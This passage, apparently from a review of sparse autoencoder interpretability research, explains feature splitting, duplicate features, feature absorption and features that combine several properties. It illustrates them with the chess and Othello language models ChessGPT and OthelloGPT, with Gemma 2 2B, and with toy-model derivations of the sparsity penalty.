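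The other 57% of features resembled features in the smaller dictionary. In some cases, two of them were narrower versions of one feature there, as in ordinary splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggests composition. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing when they traced features for technical writing across three dictionary sizes. Some features merged as others split, so they did not form a tree.

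These results make it less likely that some dictionary size gives exactly one feature per property. A small dictionary leaves out some features, and a larger one adds some of them but also divides or merges existing ones. The GPT-2 dictionaries also show no natural size at which to stop. Those with 12,288 and 98,304 features both had an L0 of 43.9, but the error fell from 1.46 to 1.14 with the larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size produces a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

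They studied only language models, and a game might be easier because it has a limited number of pieces and squares. But there is little reason to expect the same dictionary width to give the best match for every board property. A small dictionary might have a general feature for a knight on f3, which is common, and nothing for a king on h8, which is rare. A large one might have a good feature for the king but only several narrow features for the knight, each covering some of the positions where it is on f3.

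### Splits and duplicates

Two features can also duplicate each other, representing the same property and firing on the same positions rather than dividing those positions between them as split features do. The standard sparsity penalty does little to prevent duplication, because it is the same for one feature with a strength of 1 as for two identical features with a strength of 0.5 each.

Decoder directions cannot tell the two cases apart. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare them with a second measure, co-activation:

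$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Here $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the strengths of the two features and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The result is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their strengths always rise and fall in proportion. They prove that the two measures can disagree completely even when reconstruction is perfect. Two features can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point at right angles and always fire together.

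They model a split as one general feature in the first dictionary and several features in the second, all with the same direction, that divide the general feature's inputs between them. Each part's co-activation with the general feature is the square root of its share of the general feature's total squared strength. If two knight features divide the positions 60 to 40, and the strength is the same throughout, their co-activations with the general feature are 0.77 and 0.63. Their co-activation with each other is 0, whereas two exact duplicates would score 1. (Because the directions in this model are identical, the split does not improve the reconstruction. Real splits presumably involve slightly different directions.)

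A k-sparse probe also distinguishes splits from duplicates. F1 rises when the probe adds the second part of a split, which covers positions the first part missed, but stays level when it adds a duplicate.

### Thirty features for check

The most direct evidence of splitting in a game comes from Kutasov and Steinberg's *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*. They examined the 30 features for "the player to move is in check" in a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 3,900 of which ever fired. For each of the 30, they collected the positions where it fired strongly, recorded facts such as which piece was attacking the king and from what direction, and kept any description that applied to most of the positions.

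Several features detected a particular kind of check. Feature 3911 responded to knights, 3168 to a rook or queen attacking from the side, 2794 mainly to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left, and 614 to a rook or queen attacking from above. Feature 2381 appeared to duplicate 614, since it responded to essentially the same checks and the strengths of the two were highly correlated. The thirty features therefore did not each represent a separate part of the property. Many of the others had no clear description, and almost all of the clear descriptions had exceptions.

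The 30 features had counted as perfect classifiers of check, but for most of them this can only refer to precision, since a feature for knight checks has to miss checks by bishops. In a reply below their post, Kutasov and Steinberg confirm that many of the features fire only in check but miss many cases of it.

A board property can have many partial features and still have a single feature that matches it very well. Karvonen and colleagues report a coverage of 1.00 for check, which requires one feature that catches practically every check. That general feature might exist alongside the narrow ones in the same dictionary, or it might come from a different dictionary, since the published figure is the best across all dictionaries.

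Check is also unusual because these features seem to depend on the plus sign in the move text. A feature for knight checks might simply combine the "N" and the "+" in a move such as "Nd4+". A feature for attacks from above the king is harder to explain this way, because the text of the attacking move does not include the king's position.

The move notation may also divide a property among features. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters in the text into seven groups, such as full stops, spaces and the "x" that marks a capture. Almost half of all features fired strongly nearly always within one group. They suspect that many of the 30 check features have little effect on predictions after a full stop, the only place where Karvonen and colleagues measured them. If the dictionary has separate check features for different points in the text, coverage would not show it.

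The evidence is less direct for pieces on squares. Karvonen and colleagues also predicted each board property by combining all the features that were at least 95% precise for it. In their comparison of individual properties, this raised the score for pieces on squares from 0.41 with the best single feature to 0.67. On the random network it lowered the score from 0.11 to 0.01, so the gain does not come from chance matches. Evidently, many features reliably indicate a piece, but each is active for only some of its appearances. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to features for configurations of several pieces, so the result is evidence that the property is divided, but not that the divisions follow openings or phases of the game.

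### Does coverage fall in wider dictionaries?

Karvonen and colleagues found that coverage rose when they doubled the dictionary width from 4,096 to 8,192 features. For the standard design, the wider dictionary had higher coverage across a range of sparsity levels. If extra width mainly broke good features into fragments, coverage should have fallen.

The rise in coverage shows that the benefits of extra width outweighed any splitting, but splitting may still have occurred. Suppose the best F1 in a small dictionary is 0.90 for the knight on f3 and 0.10 for a rare piece placement, for an average of 0.50. In a larger dictionary, the knight feature might split so that its best fragment scores 0.75, while a new feature raises the rare placement to 0.60. The average rises to 0.68 even though the match for the knight is worse. Coverage also uses the best-scoring feature for each property, so a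 larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match.

The comparison in ChessGPT and OthelloGPT covers only one doubling in dictionary size, while the base64 feature split over a 32-fold increase. Cao and colleagues kept every dictionary in their 2026 comparison at 8,192 features, so their scores do not cover a wider range. Karvonen and colleagues compare their two sizes only by average scores, so common properties such as the knight on f3 may have lost their best match while rarer ones gained one.

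## Why does a general feature stay silent when a more specific one fires?

A general feature can stay silent because a more specific feature already supplies what it would have added. Suppose a chess dictionary has one feature for "the player to move has a queen" and another for "the player to move has a queen on d4". Whenever the d4 feature fires, the player must have a queen, so the d4 feature's decoder direction can include the general content too. The general feature can then switch off for queens on d4 without making the reconstruction less accurate. This is called absorption, and it lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of two.

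The general feature ends up detecting queens except where the more specific feature fires. Every position where the general feature fires has a queen, so a researcher who inspects only those positions will notice nothing wrong. To find the exceptions, the researcher has to look for positions that have a queen but where the general feature doesn't fire. Absorption reuses a specific feature that is already in the dictionary, so unlike splitting, it doesn't need an additional one.

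### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Absorption depends on a hierarchy in which a specific property implies a general one. *A is for Absorption* proves that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the network's direction for the general property and $\mathbf{f}_2$ its direction for the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$ when only the general property holds, $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ when both hold, and zero when neither does.

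The proof considers a family of autoencoders with two features. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption.

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
| Specific feature | $\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1$ |

When only the general property holds, the general feature has a strength of 1 and the specific feature a strength of 0, so the reconstruction is $\mathbf{f}_1$, as it should be. When both hold, the specific feature has a strength of 1, and the general feature has a strength of

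$$(\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2) = 1 - \delta$$

The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{f}_1 + (\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\mathbf{f}_1) = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$$

which is again exact. The general feature contributes less as $\delta$ rises, and the specific feature makes up the difference.

Since the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. If both properties hold with probability $p_{11}$ and only the general one with probability $p_{10}$, the average total strength of the two features is

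$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The cost falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, provided the specific property ever occurs. It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general feature is silent whenever the specific one fires. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the cost falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof compares only autoencoders within this family, so it does not rule out some other arrangement with a lower loss. It also lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer as it takes on general content. Many autoencoders, including those that Karvonen and colleagues trained on chess and Othello, fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. The specific feature then has to fire more strongly to compensate, and the cost becomes

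$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

With the same probabilities, this falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The incentive is smaller but still favours full absorption.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a related explanation for why absorption persists even with careful training. It proves that hierarchies produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the loss. Roughly, these are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss, so training can get stuck there.

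### The four-feature experiment

*A is for Absorption* also reports experiments with small autoencoders trained on artificial data whose underlying directions were known. The data had four directions at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. Each sample was the sum of its active directions, and the autoencoder had four features, one for each direction.

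The autoencoder recovered all four directions perfectly when they were active independently of one another. The researchers then allowed one of the 5% directions to be active only when the 25% direction was also active. They kept its overall frequency at 5% and changed nothing else.

After this change, the general feature still had the correct decoder direction, but its encoder had learned to switch off whenever the specific direction was active. The specific feature's decoder had become a sum of the general and specific directions. The general feature therefore missed a fifth of the samples it should have detected (0.05 out of 0.25). The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated directions perfectly. The dictionary had a feature available for every direction, so a shortage of space cannot explain the result.

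Absorption also appears without a penalty on strength. Another experiment used a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits active features to a fixed average per sample, in this case two. The data had twelve directions. The general one was active in 40% of samples, the specific one in 60% of those, and the other ten in 15% of samples each. Without absorption, representing every active direction would take an average of 2.14 features per sample, which is over the limit. Full absorption lowers this to 1.90. The autoencoder again learned a clear absorption pattern.

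### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

The best-known example in a real network comes from the first-letter tests on the language model Gemma 2 2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for one of the model's early layers, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short". A linear probe could still detect from the activations that "short" starts with S. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead.

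Feature 1085's decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether Gemma uses this contribution. They gave it examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of "short". They measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other letters, and how much this gap shrank when they set each feature to zero. The effect was above 6 for feature 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other feature.

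This could have been because feature 1085 carries the meaning of "short" rather than its first letter. The researchers removed only the S direction from the feature's contribution and repeated the test. Setting the rest to zero no longer had a significant effect, so feature 1085 was evidently supplying the content that normally comes from feature 6510.

### Partial absorption

In practice, the general feature sometimes fires weakly instead of going silent. *A is for Absorption* calls this partial absorption and reproduces it in the four-feature experiment by varying the strength of the general direction. The table shows some of the results.

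| General direction in the data | Specific direction in the data | General feature's strength | Specific feature's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The specific feature's decoder contains the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it cannot adjust when only the general direction becomes stronger or weaker. In this example, it always supplies about 0.78 of the general direction. The general feature adds whatever is missing, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row nothing is missing, so the general feature stays silent.

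A loose hierarchy can also cause partial absorption. When the specific direction occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the general feature's strength dropped to 0.67 whenever both were present. In chess, a white bishop on g2 often comes with a white pawn on g3, though neither implies the other. A feature for the pawn might therefore fire more weakly when a feature for the bishop is active.

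The cut-offs used for coverage, which are fractions of a feature's greatest strength, can cause this weak activity to be counted as silence. Suppose the general feature in the table has a greatest strength of 1.5. With a cut-off of 0, it counts as firing in the second and third rows. With a cut-off of 0.1, it must exceed 0.15, so only the second row counts. With a cut-off of 0.2, it must exceed 0.30, so neither row counts. The same dictionary can therefore appear to have a lot of absorption at one cut-off and little at another.

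### How researchers measure absorption

A feature can miss cases for many reasons, so a measure of absorption has to check that another feature carries the missing content. *A is for Absorption* does this in four steps for each letter:

1. Find the main features for the letter with k-sparse probes. All parts of a split count as main features, so an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features fires, up to a limit of 200.
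3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would harm the model's answer.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. For example, the probe might correctly classify 1,000 words that start with S, of which the main features miss 150. If 60 of those 150 pass the last step, the rate is 6%. The researchers set the thresholds by inspection and say that any similarity threshold from 0 to 0.05, or any lead threshold from 0.5 to 3.0, would work about as well.

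"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once.

The researchers consider the rate an underestimate. It leaves out partial absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely silent. It also leaves out cases where several features share the missing content, because one feature must clearly dominate. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

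Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for language-model dictionaries, revised the measure to cover these cases. When they inspected examples by hand, they found that in some dictionaries most absorption was partial, shared among several features, or both. Their version replaces the test on the model's answers with a calculation of how much each feature adds along the probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$. For feature $i$, this is its strength $a_i$ times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe, $\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$. The score for one word is

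$$\frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} a_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p} + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}$$

The score is zero if the main features account for all of the probe direction in the original activation. The final result is the average score over all words the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the activation for a word contains 10 units of the S direction, of which the main features supply 6 and other features supply 3. The score is 3/(6 + 3), or 0.33. The original measure would count no absorption here because a main feature is firing.

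The revised measure may overcount instead. Its default settings require no minimum contribution or similarity and don't limit the number of absorbing features. Any active feature that overlaps slightly with the probe direction therefore adds to the score, even if it doesn't represent something more specific. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both fractional absorption and a stricter measure, full absorption, which requires the main features to be practically silent and one other feature to supply at least 40% of the probe direction.

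Despite these differences, *SAEBench* and the original study agree on the main trends. In *SAEBench*, absorption fell as more features were active at once. It rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly for one training method.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for a dictionary in which one general direction replaces the specific ones, such as a single "fruit" direction instead of separate directions for apple, banana and pear. The paper calculates that if $k$ specific concepts are active at once, and each adds a distinct component of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction, the general direction gives a lower loss once the penalty per active feature reaches $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. Here the general feature fires and the specific ones are missing, which is the reverse of what happens with "short", so results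 under the two definitions are not comparable.

### Hierarchies among board properties

Chess has many hierarchies of the kind that lead to absorption. The right to castle kingside implies the right to castle, a queen on d4 implies a queen on the board, and a check by a knight implies a check. The 768 piece-on-square properties in chess and the 128 Othello properties contain no such hierarchy. In chess, for example, a knight on f3 doesn't imply any particular piece on another square. But a dictionary can also have features for combinations of pieces, and a combination implies each of its parts. A feature for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" could therefore absorb part of the general feature for the knight.

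In the queen and castling examples, the general property also never holds without a specific one. A player has a queen exactly when there is a queen on one of the 64 squares, and can still castle exactly when at least one of the two castling rights remains. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* assumes this kind of hierarchy. If the dictionary has a feature for every specific case, absorption can stop the general feature from firing at all.

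This could easily happen with queens. A player rarely has more than one, so normally only one of the 64 specific features would fire, and it could carry all the general content. The general queen feature would then almost never be needed.

Castling is more complicated because players start the game with both rights. If the kingside and queenside features each carried the full "can castle" content, the reconstruction would include it twice. They could each carry half instead. When a player has both rights, the halves add up to the full amount and the general feature stays silent. When only one right remains, the general feature fires at half strength to supply the rest. Under the assumptions of the proof above, the reconstruction is exact in both cases, and the total strength falls from 3 to 2 with both rights and from 2 to 1.5 with one. The general feature would then miss every position early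 in the game, when both players can still castle on either side.

### Which chess scores fit absorption?

No one appears to have published an absorption rate for a chess or Othello dictionary. Cao and colleagues, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and *Playing Dumb* all use coverage, board reconstruction or AUROC. None of these scores measures whether another feature encodes what a silent feature misses.

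Karvonen and colleagues published scores for individual chess properties that offer some indirect evidence. The next table compares the best single feature for each property with a prediction that combines all features at least 95% precise for that property. The last column gives the largest share of cases the single feature could be missing. This limit follows from the F1 score, because a feature needs a recall of at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$ to reach a given F1, even if its precision is perfect.

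| Board property | Best single feature (F1) | Precise features combined (F1) | Most the single feature could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 0% |
| Player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.97 | 8% |
| Castling rights (either side) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 31% |
| Kingside castling rights | 0.81 | 0.98 | 32% |
| Queenside castling rights | 0.81 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Threatened squares (average) | 0.71 | 0.93 | 45% |
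| Can capture the queen | 0.48 | 0.62 | 68% |
| Piece on square (average) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 74% |

The score for check does not fit absorption, because at least one dictionary has a feature that fires on practically every check. No feature for knight checks or rook checks can have kept it from firing. But the features for check seem to respond to the plus sign in the notation, so the result may not carry over to properties that the network must compute from the position.

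The queen's score of 0.96 does not fit absorption either. If features for particular squares had absorbed the general queen feature, the general feature should miss far more than 8% of cases. But this is weak evidence, because the random network scores almost as well. The feature that scores 0.96 might only track the stage of the game, and the real queen feature might have lost most of its cases to absorption.

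Absorption fits castling rights better. The best single feature scores 0.82, but the combined features reach 0.98, so most of the cases the single feature misses must activate some other feature that reliably indicates castling rights. Absorption would produce this result, because a feature that is precise for kingside rights is also precise for castling rights in general. Threatened squares show a similar gap.

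The results for detecting a chance to capture the queen also fit this explanation, since combining features raises the score from 0.48 to 0.62, close to the linear probe's 0.66. Karvonen and colleagues also show a feature that they interpret as detecting a rook's threat to a queen. Such a feature could fire instead of a more general one for attacks on the queen when the attacker is a rook, though nobody has tested whether it does.

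However, feature splitting and features that represent combinations of pieces would raise the combined scores in the same way. Coverage can also hide absorption, because it takes the best feature for each property regardless of what that feature mainly represents. A player who moves the king loses both castling rights at once, so the two rights often disappear together. A feature for kingside rights could then be the best match for castling rights in general, even if it had kept the general feature from firing. The three castling properties have almost identical scores, which would make sense if one feature were the best match for all of them.

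Results from a stronger chess network are ambiguous in the same way. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested features from Leela Chess Zero against hand-written rules. The features came from dictionaries trained to imitate the network's internal calculations rather than to reconstruct its activations. A feature for the squares a player's knight can reach had 100% precision but 61.3% recall, and one for squares of the same colour as the player's king had 100% precision but 8.6% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to splitting, since their rules are broader than what the features respond to, but absorption could produce the same numbers.

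They also found general features with no gaps. One for the opponent's knights and another for the player's own pawns both had 100% precision and recall. The knight feature fired even when more specific facts were true of the knight, such as that it was under attack. But both features come from the first layer, where the network may not have computed most of those facts yet.

Existing tools should allow a direct test on ChessGPT. For castling rights, a researcher could take the positions where the linear probe detects the right to castle but the main castling features are silent, then measure how much the other active features add along the probe's direction. Setting those features to zero would show whether ChessGPT becomes less likely to castle. The default settings from *SAEBench* would be too loose, because players usually have the right to castle early in the game. A feature for the opening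 phase would therefore probably overlap with the castling direction and count as absorption, even though being in the opening does not imply the right to castle. The test could instead count only features that are highly precise for a property that implies the right to castle, such as kingside castling rights.

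## When does one feature stand for several board properties at once?

A feature can stand for several board properties when they often occur together, because one active feature then incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Karvonen and colleagues report many such features in ChessGPT's dictionaries, including one for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Researchers disagree about where these combinations come from. The sparsity penalty may create them from properties that the network represents separately, or the network may itself compute with combinations. In the second case, the dictionary is right and the list of board properties is too simple.

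### Combinations in the chess dictionaries

The encoder can detect a combination because it forms a weighted sum and adds a constant. Suppose the sum rises by 1 for the pawn and by 1 for the knight. With a constant of −1.5, the feature is a conjunction that fires only when both pieces are present. With a constant of −0.5, it is a disjunction that fires when either piece is present, with strength 0.5 for one piece and 1.5 for both. If a researcher counts only strengths above half the maximum, this disjunction becomes a conjunction. Feature 172 from Karvonen's blog post behaves a little like this, since only its stronger activity reliably indicates the black bishop on g4 as well as the white knight on f3.

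A feature can have high precision for two properties but detect only one of them. Suppose a feature responds only to a white bishop on c4, and White has a pawn on e4 in 96% of those positions. The feature meets the 95% threshold that Karvonen and colleagues set for high precision on the pawn, although it would fire just as strongly without the pawn. Only the rare positions with the bishop but no pawn could reveal this. Some features reported to represent a configuration may therefore detect a single property that usually occurs with the others.

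The feature that appears to detect a "knight on e2 or e7" may instead detect one fact, an opposing knight one square in front of its back row. When White is to move and has a knight on e2, a feature for a knight on either square would fire, but a feature for the opponent's knight would not. The examples that Karvonen and colleagues show fit both readings, because the knight in each example belongs to the opponent.

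Whether a feature counts as a combination also depends on the list of properties. A chess player would call a rook's threat to a queen one idea. But if the list contains only pieces on squares, the feature that seems to detect this threat anywhere on the board is a long disjunction of conjunctions, such as a rook on d1, a queen on d8 and nothing between them, or a rook on a4, a queen on h4 and nothing between them.

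### Why sparsity rewards combinations

Suppose ChessGPT represents the pawn and the knight as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and adds them when both pieces are present. The sum has length √2, about 1.41. The table compares three dictionaries, assuming decoder directions of length 1.

| Features in the dictionary | Both pieces present | One piece alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn; knight | strength 2.00, no error | strength 1.00, no error |
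| Pair; pawn alone; knight alone | strength 1.41, no error | strength 1.00, no error |
| Pair only | strength 1.41, no error | strength 0.71, squared error 0.50 |

The second dictionary reconstructs everything as well as the first and has a lower penalty whenever both pieces are present. It needs one more feature, so it is worthwhile only if the pair is common. With λ = 0.1 and both pieces present in 10% of positions, it lowers the average loss by 0.006. Learning a missing piece placement that occurs in about 0.65% of positions would lower the loss by the same amount. Chess has more than 250,000 possible pairs of piece placements, so a dictionary with 8,192 features can represent only a small fraction of them this way.

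The third dictionary uses one fewer feature than the first, but makes an error whenever one piece appears alone. With the same λ, its loss is 0.06 lower each time the pieces occur together and 0.47 higher each time only one does. Its overall loss is therefore lower than the first dictionary's if the pieces occur together more than about eight times as often as only one does. This ratio can be lower if the autoencoder has a good use for the freed feature.

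One feature can stand for both the pawn and the knight without a hierarchy between them, since neither piece implies the other. In absorption, the general property keeps its own feature, but that feature does not fire where a more specific one does. In the third dictionary, by contrast, neither the pawn nor the knight has its own feature. The second dictionary shows both effects, because its pawn feature does not fire when the pair feature does.

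In board games, the limit on active features can also lead one feature to stand for several properties. A chess position can have 32 pieces, so a dictionary with one feature for each piece on its square would sometimes need 32 active features for the pieces alone. An Othello board can hold 64 discs. An autoencoder that activates fewer features than there are pieces has to leave some out, rely on its constant offset for those that are usually present, or let one feature cover several.

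### Toy experiments

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on artificial data with known features. Each input contained either x₁ or x₂ and either y₁ or y₂, and the four possible pairs were equally common. A tiny network learned to compress each input into two numbers and reconstruct the input from them. It stored x₁ and x₂ as opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ as opposite directions along a perpendicular axis.

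An autoencoder trained on the two numbers usually learned the four diagonals, each of which stands for a pair such as x₂ with y₁, although it could have learned the four axis directions. Changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty did not reliably prevent this, and neither did adding a penalty on features with similar directions.

The first version of the experiment is weak evidence because the two features in each input always had the same strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal. Readers objected that such data gives no reason to treat the axes as the true features, and Anders agreed. In a second version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more consistently.

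The sparsity penalty explains this result. If the strengths are $u$ and $v$, the two ways of reconstructing the input have a total strength of

$$\text{axes: } u + v \qquad\qquad \text{diagonals: } \sqrt{2}\,\max(u, v)$$

The average is 1.00 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the diagonals are slightly cheaper even though the strengths are unrelated.

In a third version, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More of the best autoencoders now found the true features, but some still learned pairs. The penalty cannot explain these failures. Assuming perfect reconstruction, the penalty for a single feature of strength $u$ is $u$ on the axes and 1.41$u$ on the diagonals, and the average penalty over all inputs is 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The diagonals have the lower average only when fewer than about 22% of the inputs contain a single feature. The autoencoders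 that learned pairs had presumably become stuck in a poor solution. In reply to a reader who suspected this, Anders said that larger dictionaries trained on more features seemed to get stuck less often.

Two sets of two features are also an unusually favourable case for combinations, because there are as many pairs as features. Two sets of $N$ features each make $N^2$ pairs but only $2N$ features, so with $N = 10$ there would be 20 features and 100 pairs, each of them rare. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the true features when $N$ is large, but they leave open what happens if two features almost always occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) supports this concern with a theoretical result that its own training method recovers every feature only if features occur together less often than a critical rate.

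In chess, most pairs of placements are rare, so a dictionary gains little from learning them. But players repeat the same openings, so some pairs, such as a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, are very common.

### Breaking features into parts

Features that combine several properties may become more common as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features could have one for each colour and each shape, and two would be active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features could have one for each coloured shape, so only one would be active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a feature for "blue".

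Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real network, GPT-2 Small. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction.

Many of the parts made sense. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Others were harder to explain, such as the part for Californian cities in a feature for the Android operating system. In a test on 1,000 features, the language model GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the description of the whole feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

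The parts also resembled features from an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each part with its closest counterpart from smaller dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that features in larger dictionaries often combine features from smaller ones, and so are not basic units.

However, the parts account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the rest may be specific to Einstein and not reducible to a list of attributes. Einstein also differs from a pawn and knight pair because being Einstein implies being a scientist. The "scientist" part could therefore come from absorption, whereas a direction for the chess pair might contain nothing beyond the two pieces. This would be easy to check in ChessGPT, because linear probes already give a direction for each piece. A researcher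 could subtract the pawn and knight directions from the pair feature's decoder direction and see what remains.

By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger dictionaries recover more of a network's basic features, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that the network's activations are built from a fixed set of these features, that any one of them sometimes occurs without any given other, and that the autoencoder is allowed as many active features as the network's own representation requires.

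They illustrate the argument with someone who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word that cancels the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more of the vocabulary and describe the lone tree with one word instead of two.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn text into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. One of the other features, a combination related to the word "transform", fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in the largest dictionary.

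Leask and colleagues break a large dictionary's features into parts that resemble a smaller dictionary's features, while Peng and colleagues do the reverse, breaking a small dictionary's features into those of a larger one. Neither method independently establishes which dictionary's features are basic.

The number of active features may explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in their smallest dictionaries and 128 in their largest. The GPT-2 dictionaries stayed at around 35 to 44 active features as they grew, so the larger ones could use their extra features mainly to describe each input more compactly. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a feature for words beginning with "a" failed to activate on many of those words in medium-sized dictionaries, but activated on them again in the largest. The failures disappeared when the medium-sized dictionaries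 could use as many active features as the largest. This suggests that a tight limit on the number of active features, more than dictionary size itself, causes general features to disappear. The experiments used text, and no one appears to have repeated them on chess or Othello.

### Combinations that the network computes

The rules of Othello give a network good reason to compute combinations. Let $s_{d,j}$ be the square $j$ steps from square $s$ in direction $d$. With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\bigvee$ for "or", the rule for a legal move to $s$ is

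$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d}\bigvee_{k \geq 1} \big[\text{yours}(s_{d,1}) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{yours}(s_{d,k}) \wedge \text{mine}(s_{d,k+1})\big]$$

A line of opposing discs can run in eight directions from the move, as long as it fits on the board. For a move to the corner a1, only three directions are available, but each allows a line of one to six opposing discs, which makes 18 patterns. A feature for one of these patterns would not match any single disc on the board well, but it would represent exactly the information needed to predict the move.

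*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* provides evidence that the network contains such patterns. In the sixth of its eight layers, 913 of the 2,048 neurons each had more than 70% of the variation in their activity explained by short rules that join conditions with "and" and "or". Sparse autoencoders for OthelloGPT usually reconstruct the activations just after this layer, which include the neurons' output.

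The study also tested whether the neurons affect the network's play. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. If those neurons compute the first pattern, switching them off should reduce the network's confidence in the move when only that pattern makes it legal, and have much less effect when only the second pattern does.

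For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the first pattern and 8% with the second. The difference was smaller when the researchers included the squares around the centre. OthelloGPT therefore uses these combinations, but it must also have other ways of predicting the same moves, since removing the neurons left most predictions intact.

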